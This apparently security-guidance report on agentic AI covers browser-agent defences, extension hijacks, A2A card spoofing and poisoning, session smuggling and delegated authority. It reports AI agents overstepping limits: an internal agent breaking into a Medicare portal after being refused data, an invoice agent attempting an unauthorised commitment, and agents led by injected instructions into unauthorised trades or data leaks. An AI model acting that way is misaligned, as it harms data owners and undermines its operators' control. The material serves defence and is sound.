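Google has published the most detailed design among these vendors. Parker's post from December 2025 explains how Chrome limits an agent that may already have read a hostile page. For each action, the process is roughly as follows:

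1. A **planner**, which is a Gemini model, reads the user's request and the page, then proposes an action. Google trains it on known attacks and uses techniques that direct it to favour the user's instructions over the page's. Parker accepts that it remains vulnerable because it reads untrusted content.
2. A **critic**, which is a separate model, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the proposed action, so instructions hidden in a page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, the planner has to try something else, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
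3. A **gating function** decides which origins are relevant to the task. The agent may read from those in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-write set. Chrome withholds content from any other origin, including frames.
4. **User confirmation** comes before certain steps. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks before the agent opens one. It also asks before signing in with a saved password. Before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to take over.

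Chrome also scans each page for injected instructions while the planner works. Another check allows a web address written by the model only if it is a known public one, because an invented address could contain private data.

In the shopping example, the recipe site would be read-only and the shop read-write. If the recipe page contained hidden instructions to open the user's bank site, the planner might propose doing so. The gating function should reject the bank site as irrelevant, but if it didn't, Chrome would still prompt the user for approval.

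This arrangement is stronger than having one model check its own actions, but attacks that resemble the task are harder to catch. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a supplier the latest contract, and hidden text in the supplier's email causes it to attach a different file. The action still looks like sending a document to the supplier, and the critic isn't given the email that would explain the change.

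Roesner and Kohlbrenner question the origin sets because they find it unclear how Chrome decides that a site is relevant and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker's earlier post partly answers the second point, because the gating function never receives web content. However, the function approves or rejects origins proposed by the planner, which has processed the page's content. An attacker can therefore influence which sites the planner proposes, but not the approval decision itself.

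The post doesn't give the criteria for relevance. This matters most for broad tasks, since a request to "find the best price" could make almost any shop relevant. Google acknowledged the researchers' report, but their paper doesn't report whether Google's response addressed this.

The full design keeps frames from unlisted origins out of the model's input, but the product tested in the study let Gemini read such frames. Parker says the first version tracked only the read-write set, which may explain the result. Alternatively, the gating may not have applied to simple summaries, or Chrome may have classified the test frame as relevant. A company that relies on the origin sets should repeat the frame test with two harmless domains it controls.

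### Other extensions in the same browser

An attacker can reach the agent through channels other than page text. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025), a talk for the web standards body W3C, lists plug-ins and other agents as outside inputs alongside the user and the web. In 2026, several research teams showed that a browser extension could take over another product's agent.

*One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the broadest case, BragJack, which the company Forever Security disclosed in September. In the five affected products, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from a trusted web page belonging to the vendor. An extension can't normally control the browser itself, but it can change web pages. The researchers' extension altered the trusted page and used it to send commands to the assistant. It needed two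 permissions that many ordinary extensions request.

| Product | What the researchers could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Read local files, use the camera and microphone | January 2026, CVE-2026-0628 |
| Edge | Control the agent | July 2026, CVE-2026-55945 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history | No CVE |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | No CVE |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | No CVE |

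These were demonstrations, and they require the user to have the attacker's extension already installed. A company can check whether it has the fixed versions of Chrome (143.0.7499.192) and Edge (150.0.4078.48). The other three have no public CVE entry to check, and the findings about them come from Forever Security's account.

Claude for Chrome had a related flaw, which LayerX named ClaudeBleed. In spring 2026, LayerX showed that an extension with no special permissions could give Claude instructions through the claude.ai website. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such outside requests to nine fixed tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported Manifold Security's finding that another extension could still start any of the nine by faking a user's click. One task reads the user's Gmail, another reads the latest Google Doc and its comments, and a third reads the calendar.

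Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the "Ask before acting" setting, where the user still had to approve the task, and 9.6 under "Act without asking", where the task ran without approval.

Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying issue. The Hacker News confirmed that the flaw was still present in version 1.0.80, and there was no patch as of 14 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that Anthropic had limited outside callers to a list of tasks without restricting who could request them. The list was still an improvement, because an attacker could no longer write the instructions.

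The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (November 2026) reports that browser extensions could abuse a feature called Claude Dispatch to approve prompts and run code through Anthropic's desktop application. Approval prompts therefore don't protect against an extension that can approve them itself.

A company that lets employees install any browser extension is trusting every extension developer with the agent's authority. The most direct remedy is to allow only approved extensions in any browser profile where an agent runs.

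### Tools offered by web pages

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. A shop could provide a function for searching its stock, so the agent wouldn't have to find the search box and interpret the results. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports a warning in Chrome's guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust.

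Tools offered by web pages carry risks similar to those of MCP servers, but someone has to add an MCP server to the host, while a page's tool could reach the agent just because the agent visited the page. Approving servers in advance or pinning their versions doesn't help with a site that no one has reviewed.

A threat model should treat these tools as text from whoever controls the page. It should also record whether the browser supports WebMCP, whether administrators can switch it off, and whether the agent can use one site's tool while holding data from another.

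### What to record for each deployment

Trail of Bits began its threat model of Comet by dividing the system into two trust zones: the user's machine, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. It then identified the tools that moved data between them, such as those that fetched pages, controlled the browser and searched the browsing history. A company can diagram any browser agent the same way and add the details below.

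A browser profile has its own cookies and logins, so an agent in a separate profile can't use the sessions in the employee's usual one. Atlas's Agent Mode can work logged in or logged out, but Zenity Labs found that Claude in Chrome always uses whatever logins its profile contains. The record should list every account in the profile.

*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) recommends keeping email, cloud consoles and source code out of agent profiles. Email is a particular concern because other services send login codes and password resets there. In Zenity's demonstrations, the agent watched Gmail for such codes and passed them to the attacker. An agent with inbox access may therefore be able to get into accounts that the profile isn't logged in to.

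**Permitted sites.** The team should write down which sites the agent may read, which it may act on, and what enforces the list. A user-approved plan is not enough to enforce it. Claude in Chrome presents a plan listing the sites it expects to visit, but Zenity Labs saw it visit Wikipedia, which wasn't in the approved plan. No attacker was involved and the visit did no harm, but it showed that the plan didn't restrict the agent to the listed sites. A browser policy or a network proxy would be more reliable.

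Even a permitted site can show the agent text from strangers. The Atlas attack began on X, in a comment under an ordinary post.

**Downloads and uploads.** A downloaded file leaves the browser's protection, and another program may open it. The record should state whether the agent can save files, where they go, and whether a malware scanner checks them. An agent that can attach files to a web form can also send them out of the company.

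**Saved passwords.** Parker says that Chrome's model has no direct access to stored passwords. This protects the password, but the agent can work in the account once the user approves a sign-in. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode have also both read passwords on a page that appeared to the user as dots. The record also needs a line for password managers that run in the browser. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) describes research covering Comet, including attacks that could take over a user's password vault within a logged-in session.

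**Local files and programs.** Ordinary web pages can't browse an employee's disk, but some agents can. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) reports that Comet gives access to the file system, while Gemini and Edge give access to localhost, meaning programs that accept connections on the user's own machine. Those programs may include local MCP servers, which could let an agent with no file tool of its own reach the employee's files.

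The record should also list the browser and extension versions, the approval mode, and the available logs. United Nations University, which argues against using Comet at work, warns that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Borah recommends logging each tool call, prompt and result at the agent level, because an ordinary web log shows only a legitimate user visiting legitimate sites.

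### Block or allow

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner similarly recommend in their paper that users avoid them for now. In their April FAQ, they only advise caution. They warn most strongly about Claude for Chrome, because it can run code in pages, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

The case for blocking AI browsers is strong. Blocking works even if a model misses an attack or an employee ignores a warning, and the company can reverse it later. A vendor can patch the flaw that let an extension issue commands. But patches can't remove the main problem, because customers want the product to read one site and act on another. United Nations University adds that Comet offers neither least privilege nor an audit trail, which some regulated companies need.

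Borah accepts the critics' account of the risk but thinks companies can limit the damage enough to allow these agents within limits. Borah advises companies to assume that someone will hijack the agent, work out the worst it could do, and remove any access it doesn't need. Borah's employer, Akto, sells security products for agents, so it benefits if companies adopt agents, but the reasoning holds regardless.

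A ban on Atlas and Comet doesn't cover Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge or an extension that an employee adds to an approved browser. The policy also needs to name features and extensions, and someone needs to review it when an update adds an agent.

An agent that researches public websites in an empty browser profile holds little that an attacker could steal, and Meta's Rule of Two permits this arrangement in a sandbox. An agent that works in an employee's everyday profile, with email open, has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Blocking that use by default seems right while the main safeguard is the model's own judgement.

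Some tasks fall in between and need one internal system, such as copying figures from public websites into a purchasing portal. A company could allow these tasks in a browser profile with only the portal's login, a fixed list of sites and no unapproved extensions. A hijacked agent could still enter false figures or place orders, so the portal should limit what the agent's account can do.

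## Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, which may belong to a different company. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), it hands over a whole task and the other agent decides how to do it, whereas an agent using MCP calls a function and decides for itself what to do with the answer.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without needing to see each other's memory, plans or tools. Companies can cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but they can't check how the other side's agent arrived at a result. Google introduced A2A in April 2025. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

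### One exchange under version 1.0

Suppose an employee asks the company's travel assistant to book a flight, and the assistant delegates the booking to an airline's agent. In A2A's terms, the assistant is the client and the airline's agent is the remote agent.

The assistant first fetches the remote agent's card, a file that gives its name, description, skills, addresses and login requirements. The card may be at a standard address on the airline's domain, in a catalogue or in the assistant's own configuration. The assistant then chooses an agent. The protocol doesn't specify how. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, explains that in Google's sample code, the harness puts every card into the model's prompt and the model chooses one.

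Next, the assistant obtains the credentials the card requires, through a process outside the protocol, and sends a message requesting a flight. The airline's agent usually replies with a task, which has an ID and a state. The state may go from "submitted" to "working". If the agent needs the departure city, it changes the state to "input required" and asks for it. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

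The assistant can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates or supply a callback address. The result arrives as one or more artifacts, such as a document or a structured booking record, and the harness adds it to the assistant's prompt.

| Step | What the assistant takes on trust | What the airline's agent takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card | The card really comes from the airline | Nothing yet |
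| Choose an agent | The agent can do what its card advertises | Nothing yet |
| Send the task | The agent will use the traveller's details only for the booking | The request reflects what the employee wants |
| Follow the states | "Working" and "completed" are true | The assistant's answers to questions are accurate |
| Receive the result | The booking exists, and its text hides no instructions | Nothing further |

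The assistant can verify the airline's domain with the same kind of certificate that web browsers use, and the airline's agent must check credentials on every request. But nothing in the protocol shows that a flight the agent reports as booked exists. To confirm the booking, the company needs another source, such as the airline's ordinary booking system.

Cancellation is also only a request. The remote agent may have already finished the task, or may not support cancelling it at that stage, so a company can't rely on cancellation as an emergency stop.

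### Spoofed and poisoned cards

The card tells the client where to send the task. In card spoofing, an attacker copies a legitimate card and changes the address, or gives an agent almost the same name as a trusted one. A client that picks the fake sends the task's data to the attacker and may act on a false result.

An attacker can attract tasks without impersonating anyone. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* demonstrates an agent card written to make the client choose that agent for every task. The test used several dummy agents and a model instructed to pick the most suitable agent from the cards. The model could judge the agents only by their own descriptions, so an exaggerated one had an advantage. A company can remove that advantage by fixing in advance which agent handles which kind of task, but it then gives up automatic discovery.

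In card poisoning, A2A's counterpart to a poisoned tool description, an attacker hides instructions for the client's model in the text of an agent card. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates this with a malicious remote agent. A harness that loads every card into the prompt, as Google's sample does, takes in outside text even from agents that never receive a task.

*We Have All the Cards* (2026) sorts card manipulation into ten types and proposes a program, SecCard, that checks a card before the client uses it. Such a check should run again whenever the card changes. Fu and colleagues point out that clients learn about a new version only by fetching the card again. A client may therefore keep using a poisoned card after its owner has fixed it.

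Some agents also give logged-in clients a longer card, which those clients should use instead of the public one. A team that checks only the public card would miss any instructions that appear only in the longer one.

### What a signature proves

A2A has allowed signed cards since version 0.3, and version 1.0 specifies how to produce and check the signature. The card's owner converts the text to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and signs it with a private key. The client converts the card it received to the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address.

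A valid signature shows that the text of an agent card hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the agent is competent or honest, or that it should be given the work. A dishonest organisation can validly sign a card containing hidden instructions. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises companies to decide separately whether to delegate to the organisation behind the key.

A card's signature can include a web address for the public key. If the client accepts a key from any address, an attacker can replace the whole card and sign the new one with their own key. The A2A specification lets clients keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't require it. A company that relies on signatures should keep one and link each key to a known supplier.

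Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before trusting a card. If a client accepts unsigned cards from a supplier that normally signs them, an attacker can bypass verification by removing the signature.

Even then, the signature covers only the card. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, can change the agent behind the address without changing the card. The postmark-mcp package turned malicious in much the same way.

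### Who can see a task, and where updates go

A task may contain an itinerary, a contract or customer records. Under version 1.0, the remote agent must check the caller's authorisation on every operation and list only the tasks the caller is allowed to see. As with MCP's state handles, knowing a task's ID shouldn't be enough to read it. The agent should also return the same error whether the task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise an outsider could find out which IDs are real by trying different ones.

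Each agent sets its own rules for who can see what, and these may depend on the user, the project or the organisation. If a company's employees reach a supplier through a shared credential, the company should ask how the supplier keeps their tasks separate.

Related tasks can also share a context ID, and a new task may inherit information from earlier ones in the same context. When a team tests access with two users, the second user should try both the first user's task ID and context ID.

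Several clients may follow one task at the same time. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) warns that someone with a stolen token might use this to listen in without interrupting the legitimate client.

For long tasks, the client can give the remote agent a callback address for updates. Like the login addresses that MCP servers supply, a callback address could point inside the recipient's network. Remote agents should therefore reject private and local addresses and, where practical, accept only addresses on an approved list.

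An outsider might also send the client a forged notice that a task is complete. The client must check the credentials that come with each notice, and should check that it created the task. Genuine notices can arrive twice, so a client that pays an invoice on completion must make sure it pays only once.

Updates sent to a callback address can include results. If the model chooses the address, hidden instructions could make it send those results to an attacker. It is safer for the harness to set the address without input from the model.

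### When a task stops for authorisation

If the airline's agent needs a payment credential, or a person's approval for a non-refundable fare, it can set the task's state to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. The client can then ask the employee, negotiate or refuse.

If the client is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up. Suppose the employee's assistant had gone through a travel agency's agent, which delegated to the airline's. The request would travel from the airline's agent to the agency's, then to the assistant and the employee.

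The credential shouldn't travel back the same way, because every agent that relays it could read, log or use it. The specification recommends giving it directly to the agent that requested it, over a secure channel. For example, the employee could sign in on the airline's site, so the agency's agent would never handle the credential. If the companies have agreed to send credentials through the chain, the specification recommends encrypting them so that only the requesting agent can read them, and binding them to that agent so that no other can use them.

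Signing in directly also lets the employee see the price and conditions on the airline's own site. A request that comes up the chain is text from the airline's agent, and the agents in between may have reworded it.

Entering the state doesn't give the agent permission to do anything. Ghumare adds that an agent must not assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The companies have to settle this themselves, for instance with delegation tokens that carry such limits.

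The agent may also resume work as soon as it has the credential, without waiting for a message from the client. A client that isn't following the task's updates might not detect that work has resumed.

### What A2A leaves to the adopter

Ghumare, Semgrep and others identify several things that A2A doesn't provide:

- **A registry.** The protocol has no central directory of agents, so a company has to build or buy its own list of those it trusts.
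- **A shared meaning for skills.** Two agents may both advertise flight booking and do different things. A model or a fixed table has to match tasks to agents.
- **Separation between customers.** A request can carry a label for the customer it belongs to, but the label has no set format.
- **Payment.** Companies that want agents to pay each other need a separate protocol.
- **Access rules.** Each remote agent decides what a logged-in caller may do. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a user who isn't allowed to book flights tricks a coordinating agent into requesting one. The attack works if the flight agent doesn't check the user's own permissions.
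- **Token lifetimes and consent.** As Semgrep points out, A2A doesn't require tokens to expire quickly, or agents to ask the user before they share sensitive data with each other.
- **Tracing.** One request can pass through several agents and their MCP servers, each with its own logs, so investigators may need records from several companies.
- **Protection against instructions passed between agents.** Red Hat noted in August 2025 that A2A had no specific control for this. Version 1.0 tells developers to sanitise content from users, but no filter can do that reliably.

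### Four protocols compared

Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with two less common protocols. Agora lets agents use shared documents to negotiate how they will communicate. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a cryptographic identity. The researchers assessed twelve risks, four for each of three stages in a protocol's life cycle. The last column of the table below gives their main reason for A2A's rating.

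| Stage | Risk | A2A, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Weak identity checks | OAuth logins limit misuse |
| Creation | Registration files that anyone can alter | Cards are unsigned |
| Creation | Name collisions | Nothing makes names unique |
| Creation | No basic security policy for new agents | Each company does its own review |
| Operation | No proof of where a component comes from | Claims in cards aren't tied to an issuer |
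| Operation | Uncontrolled data sharing | An agent can share more than the task needs |
| Operation | Excess privileges | Tokens can last too long, but narrow scopes limit the damage |
| Operation | No limits on requests | Floods of messages can stop agents coordinating |
| Update | Old credentials that still work | Replacing them is possible but not compulsory |
| Update | Return to a vulnerable version | Old flaws can come back |
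| Update | Unverified updates | Verification is optional |
| Update | Dependencies that drift apart | Separate upgrades cause recoverable errors |

The researchers scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A flaw that is easy to exploit (3) but does little harm (1) is therefore rated medium.

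At the creation stage, the researchers considered A2A safer than MCP and Agora but riskier than ANP, which they rated low to medium risk. In operation, they rated MCP and Agora high risk and A2A moderate. ANP's results were mixed because its identity checks are strong but its many layers can make a successful attack worse. At the update stage, they rated all four medium to high risk, with MCP and Agora the worst.

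These ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs. Few public deployments existed, so the researchers had no incident data, and a high rating doesn't mean that attacks are common. Their one experiment, on tools with the same name, covered only MCP.

Version 1.0 has also made parts of the A2A assessment out of date. Cards can now carry signatures, so the risk of altered cards depends on whether companies sign and verify them. The paper describes A2A as backward-compatible, but version 1.0 changed the message format and requires clients to state which version they use. Agents can still fall back to the old version, because they must treat a request that states no version as 0.3. A company can rule this out by switching off support for 0.3.

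Several of A2A's better ratings also depend on OAuth tokens with narrow permissions. A card can specify a different login method, such as a long-lived API key, in which case those ratings no longer apply.

### How errors and instructions spread

If the airline's agent reads a poisoned web page and copies the hidden instructions into its result, the travel assistant receives them from a partner it trusts.

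*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how malicious instructions can replicate by including a command for each agent to pass them on. A compromised agent may also reword them, so a filter that looks for the original text will miss them. If the instructions start with another organisation's agent, the company cannot see or control the path they take.

Errors can spread without an attacker. Suppose one agent misreads a price and a second puts it in a summary. A third agent then receives the figure with no sign that it may be wrong. If agents pass along the source of each important figure, later agents and people can check it.

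A malicious agent can do more than a malicious web page because it can hold a conversation and adapt to the answers. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, calls its version of this attack "agent session smuggling". eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes two demonstrations the team built with A2A. In the first, a financial assistant delegated a task to a malicious research agent, which asked harmless-looking follow-up questions and obtained the assistant's system instructions, tool settings and chat history. In the second, hidden instructions led the assistant to make unauthorised stock trades.

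Unit 42 says the attack doesn't reveal a flaw in A2A itself and would work on any protocol that supports conversations with memory. But A2A's "input required" state gives a remote agent a legitimate reason to ask questions. The harness can limit what the client reveals in its answers, and the trading system can require approval from outside the conversation.

None of these works reports an attack on an A2A system in production. This is only weak evidence of safety, because A2A has been in production for a short time. In December 2025, Semgrep saw few production systems. By the end of the protocol's first year, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reported production use in large companies.

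*Mind Viruses* (2026) measured how well an idea can spread through a network of agents. Each agent worked in sessions inside its own isolated sandbox. The researchers let infected agents interact with others and tracked the idea from one agent to the next. The researchers used a language model to check whether the new agent's files both reflected the idea and contained instructions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. The sandboxes didn't prevent infection, because the idea spread through the agents' interactions.

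In one example, the infection rate at the third step of the chain was about 16%. Under the paper's rule, the number of agents infected with an idea grows only if each infected agent interacts with more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that an interaction infects the other agent. At 16%, the threshold is 6.25 agents.

If each agent has ten contacts, one infected agent would infect 1.6 others on average, who would infect about 2.6, who would infect about 4.1. With five contacts each, the averages would fall from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.51, and the idea would tend to die out. The rule assumes that *p* stays the same and that every contact is with an uninfected agent, so it is only a rough guide for a real company. Even so, a partial filter may not be enough, because halving the infection rate to 8% raises the threshold to only 12.5 contacts, which a busy coordinating agent could easily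 exceed.

A company can test its own chain of agents by planting a harmless false fact, such as an invented product code. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) contaminated only the first agent in a chain of four, so any contamination found later must have passed between agents. It ran 100 trials for each defence and recorded how far the contamination spread and whether it reached the final output. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one message per run and checked the finished work for it.

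The test should also count corrections, since a later agent may catch the mistake. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracked corrections across 500 runs, half with two agents and half with three. If the false code often reaches the end of the chain, the company can add a check between the agents, such as looking up every product code in its own database, and run the test again.

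## Whose authority an agent acts under, and when it exceeds it

Every agent in a chain needs a credential to do its part. A valid credential gives the agent access to a system, but it doesn't show that anyone authorised what the agent does there. OpenAI warns that connecting a tool does not give an agent permission to use everything the tool offers. OpenAI's invoice agent passed every individual check and still tried to make a commitment nobody had authorised.

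The company therefore has to record the limits of each task somewhere that other systems can check.

### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose a support employee asks an assistant to refund a customer £80. The company has 40,000 customers, and this employee handles 200 of them. The assistant could use the employee's login, a service account shared with other agents, or its own identity with authority delegated for this task.

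| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Own identity, delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers exposed if someone hijacks the agent | 200, plus the employee's email and files | Up to 40,000 | 1 |
| How long the access lasts | Until the employee's session ends | Until someone changes the key | Until the token expires, perhaps ten minutes |
| Who the payment system's log names | The employee | The service account | The agent and the employee |
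| Effect of revoking access | Locks the employee out | Stops every agent on the account | Stops this task's access |

Most browser agents work the first way. If the employee denies issuing the refund, the company may have no record that settles the question.

A shared account makes the assistant a confused deputy, because anyone who can give it instructions can use its access, including an employee with no right to see the customer's record. These accounts often rely on a fixed API key, a practice that *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls an antipattern. Anyone who copies the key can use it, it doesn't identify the user, and companies find it hard to replace.

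Under the third arrangement, the access token has one field for the agent and another for the employee, and the payment system uses both to decide whether to allow the request. A hijacked agent can still misuse the access it has, for instance by refunding an order that doesn't qualify. An attacker who takes over the agent's software, rather than just its current task, can also wait for more tasks and collect a token for each.

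Some agents run on a schedule and don't act on behalf of a user. They act under their own authority, so it is correct to record only the agent in the log. The company needs a separate record of who owns the agent and is accountable for it.

### Delegating authority for one task

The refund shows how the third arrangement works. The steps below combine descriptions from OpenAI and from Kasselman and colleagues. The times and amounts are invented.

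1. The employee signs in through the company's single sign-on, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey. The assistant never receives a password.
2. The runtime, which is the running copy of the agent's software, proves what it is. The company's platform checks details such as where the runtime is running and whether its code matches the approved version. It then issues a short-lived credential tied to a private key.
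3. The company's identity system creates a task token. This names the employee, the runtime and the permitted purpose, which is to refund £80 on one order.
4. The harness exchanges the task token for an access token that only the payment service will accept. It expires after ten minutes.
5. The payment service checks that the access token is genuine, current and intended for this service. It also checks that this agent may make this refund for this employee. A request for £800 should fail here, even though the token is valid.
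6. When the task ends, the remaining authority expires and someone reviews any lasting effects.

The payment service may consist of several programs. If they pass the access token to one another, someone who finds it in a log could use it for another payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which works only for this refund and amount.

They also forbid giving the model any of these credentials. Hidden instructions then can't make the model reveal a token, but they can still make it send the harness a request that uses one.

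The hardest part is deciding what the task token should allow. Kasselman and colleagues call the employee's request a "mission", but their draft doesn't cover how to translate it into permissions. "Refund £80 on this order" is easy to translate, but "Sort out this customer's complaint" might justify a refund, a replacement or a search through years of correspondence. If the model writes the list of permissions after reading the customer's email, an attacker can use the email to influence the list. It is safer to choose permissions from fixed templates before the agent reads any outside text.

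A legitimate task may need permissions that its template doesn't include. The agent should then pause until the employee or a manager approves a new grant. Under the draft, clicking "approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the authorisation server has to issue the permission. The server could ask through a separate app on the employee's phone, which would be harder for a compromised harness to imitate. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing standard for such requests fits poorly when the need arises halfway through a task.

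### The state of the standards

Their draft belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft shows how to combine existing protocols and doesn't define a new one. Its six authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, several of which sell identity or security products.

The third revision of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues came out on 6 July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, so OpenAI's August guide is out of date in describing it as an individual draft. Adoption means the group has taken on the work, but the text isn't yet a standard and the details may change.

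The draft treats every agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a program on a cloud server. Its authors argued at a June meeting, recorded in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), that "AI is software" and that nobody needs to start from scratch. One participant, Yaron Sheffer, supported the work but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain which parts could work alone and which needed the others.

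According to the IETF minutes, one participant at the group's July meeting doubted that all agents are workloads and asked about an agent that has only a client ID and a secret. This matters because step 2 relies on a platform that can vouch for the software. A cloud server usually has such a platform, but an employee's laptop may not. The authors had suggested in June that a company's device-management software could check laptops.

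*Assembly Required*, from IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, accepts the label but points out that the risks differ, because an agent picks its tools while it runs and one task may cross several companies' systems.

NIST, the US standards agency, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on agent security and summarised the responses, in a document OpenAI cites. Collecting responses is an early step, so a company that needs agent identities now will have to build on OAuth and the tools it already uses for other software.

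### Where the record of who asked gets lost

Suppose the assistant passes the refund request to a separate refunds agent. That agent calls a payment tool, which calls the payment system. The employee's name can be lost at any of these handovers.

Using a shared account may immediately erase the record of whose authority the assistant is acting under. Even if the assistant has a proper delegated token, the refunds agent might use the assistant's credentials. Karthik Rampalli described this problem with sub-agents at the IETF group's July meeting. Every request appears to the receiving system to come from the agent in charge, so investigators can't tell which sub-agent acted. Rampalli proposed recording each step of the delegation, while another participant said existing OAuth methods could prevent agents from sharing credentials.

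If the refunds agent uses its own identity to request access on its own behalf, the log records the right agent but no employee. To record both, the agent has to exchange the token it received for one that identifies both the agent and the employee it acts for.

The payment tool can also lose the employee's name. If it connects to the payment system with a single stored key, as many tools do, the payment system's log records only the tool's name. Forwarding the agent's token would preserve the employee's name, but it would also let anyone who compromises the tool reuse the token elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues say tools should exchange the token for a new one instead.

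These exchanges are harder between companies. Transaction tokens mostly work within one trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same authority for identities. The draft describes a way to obtain access from another company's authorisation server, but that server has to trust the first company's server. A separate IETF draft on delegation between organisations lists the gaps and requirements without specifying a solution.

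Even when every token is correct, entries in the separate A2A and MCP logs may be hard to link. Ghumare recommends labelling every trace with A2A's task and context IDs from the start. The company should add the same IDs to the tool logs. Otherwise, an investigator may have to match a refund to a conversation by comparing timestamps.

Kasselman and colleagues set out a minimum audit record:

- the agent, and the user or system it acted for
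- the resource and the action requested
- the decision to allow or refuse it, and any risk information behind that decision
- the time and an ID that links related events
- any later revocation, with its cause

OpenAI's list adds the result of the action and what it changed. Without those, an investigator could see that the payment service allowed the refund but not whether the money was sent.

OpenAI also recommends collecting logs from the gateway, the machine and the harness. The gateway's log can show what the agent attempted and with what authority. The machine's log can show the state of the software at the time, and the harness's log can help explain why the agent acted. Collecting everything would create a privacy problem, so OpenAI advises keeping references and decisions while limiting the stored content.

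Even a complete record identifies the person who started the task, but that person may not have caused the action. If hidden text in the customer's email led the agent to refund the wrong order, the log will correctly show that the agent acted for the employee. The investigator also needs to know which documents the agent had read, or the employee may take the blame.

### Stopping a task and revoking its access

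OpenAI describes stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as "separate operations". Suppose a security analyst sees the assistant issuing refunds that nobody requested and stops it. The refunds agent may continue working if it already has its own token, because stopping the assistant doesn't cancel that token.

If the analyst revokes the tokens but leaves the agents running, the agents can continue any work that needs no token. The payment service may also have accepted fifty refunds into a queue, and may process them without checking the tokens again.

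Revocation may not take effect immediately either. A payment service can check some tokens without contacting the server that issued them. If the analyst revokes such a token two minutes into its ten-minute life, the service may accept it for another eight minutes. For other tokens, the service must contact the issuer at every check, which makes revocation take effect sooner but adds a request each time.

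The draft's remedy is a shared signalling system that can notify each service when a user's or an agent's access changes. Services that receive a revocation notice must stop relying on the old permission, but services don't have to subscribe to the notices. A company therefore needs to know which of its services subscribe and how long tokens stay valid at the others.

The response should stop issuing new tokens, end the running task and its sub-tasks, revoke tokens already issued, and check for queued work. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that contains the problem, which is only possible if agents don't share accounts. It also recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy. One useful drill is to stop a harmless test task halfway through, then check whether any system still accepts its tokens and whether any delegated work still finishes.

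### Two incidents without an outside attacker

Two incidents in 2026 began with OpenAI's own agents, and no outsider had told them to attack anything.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, based on documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

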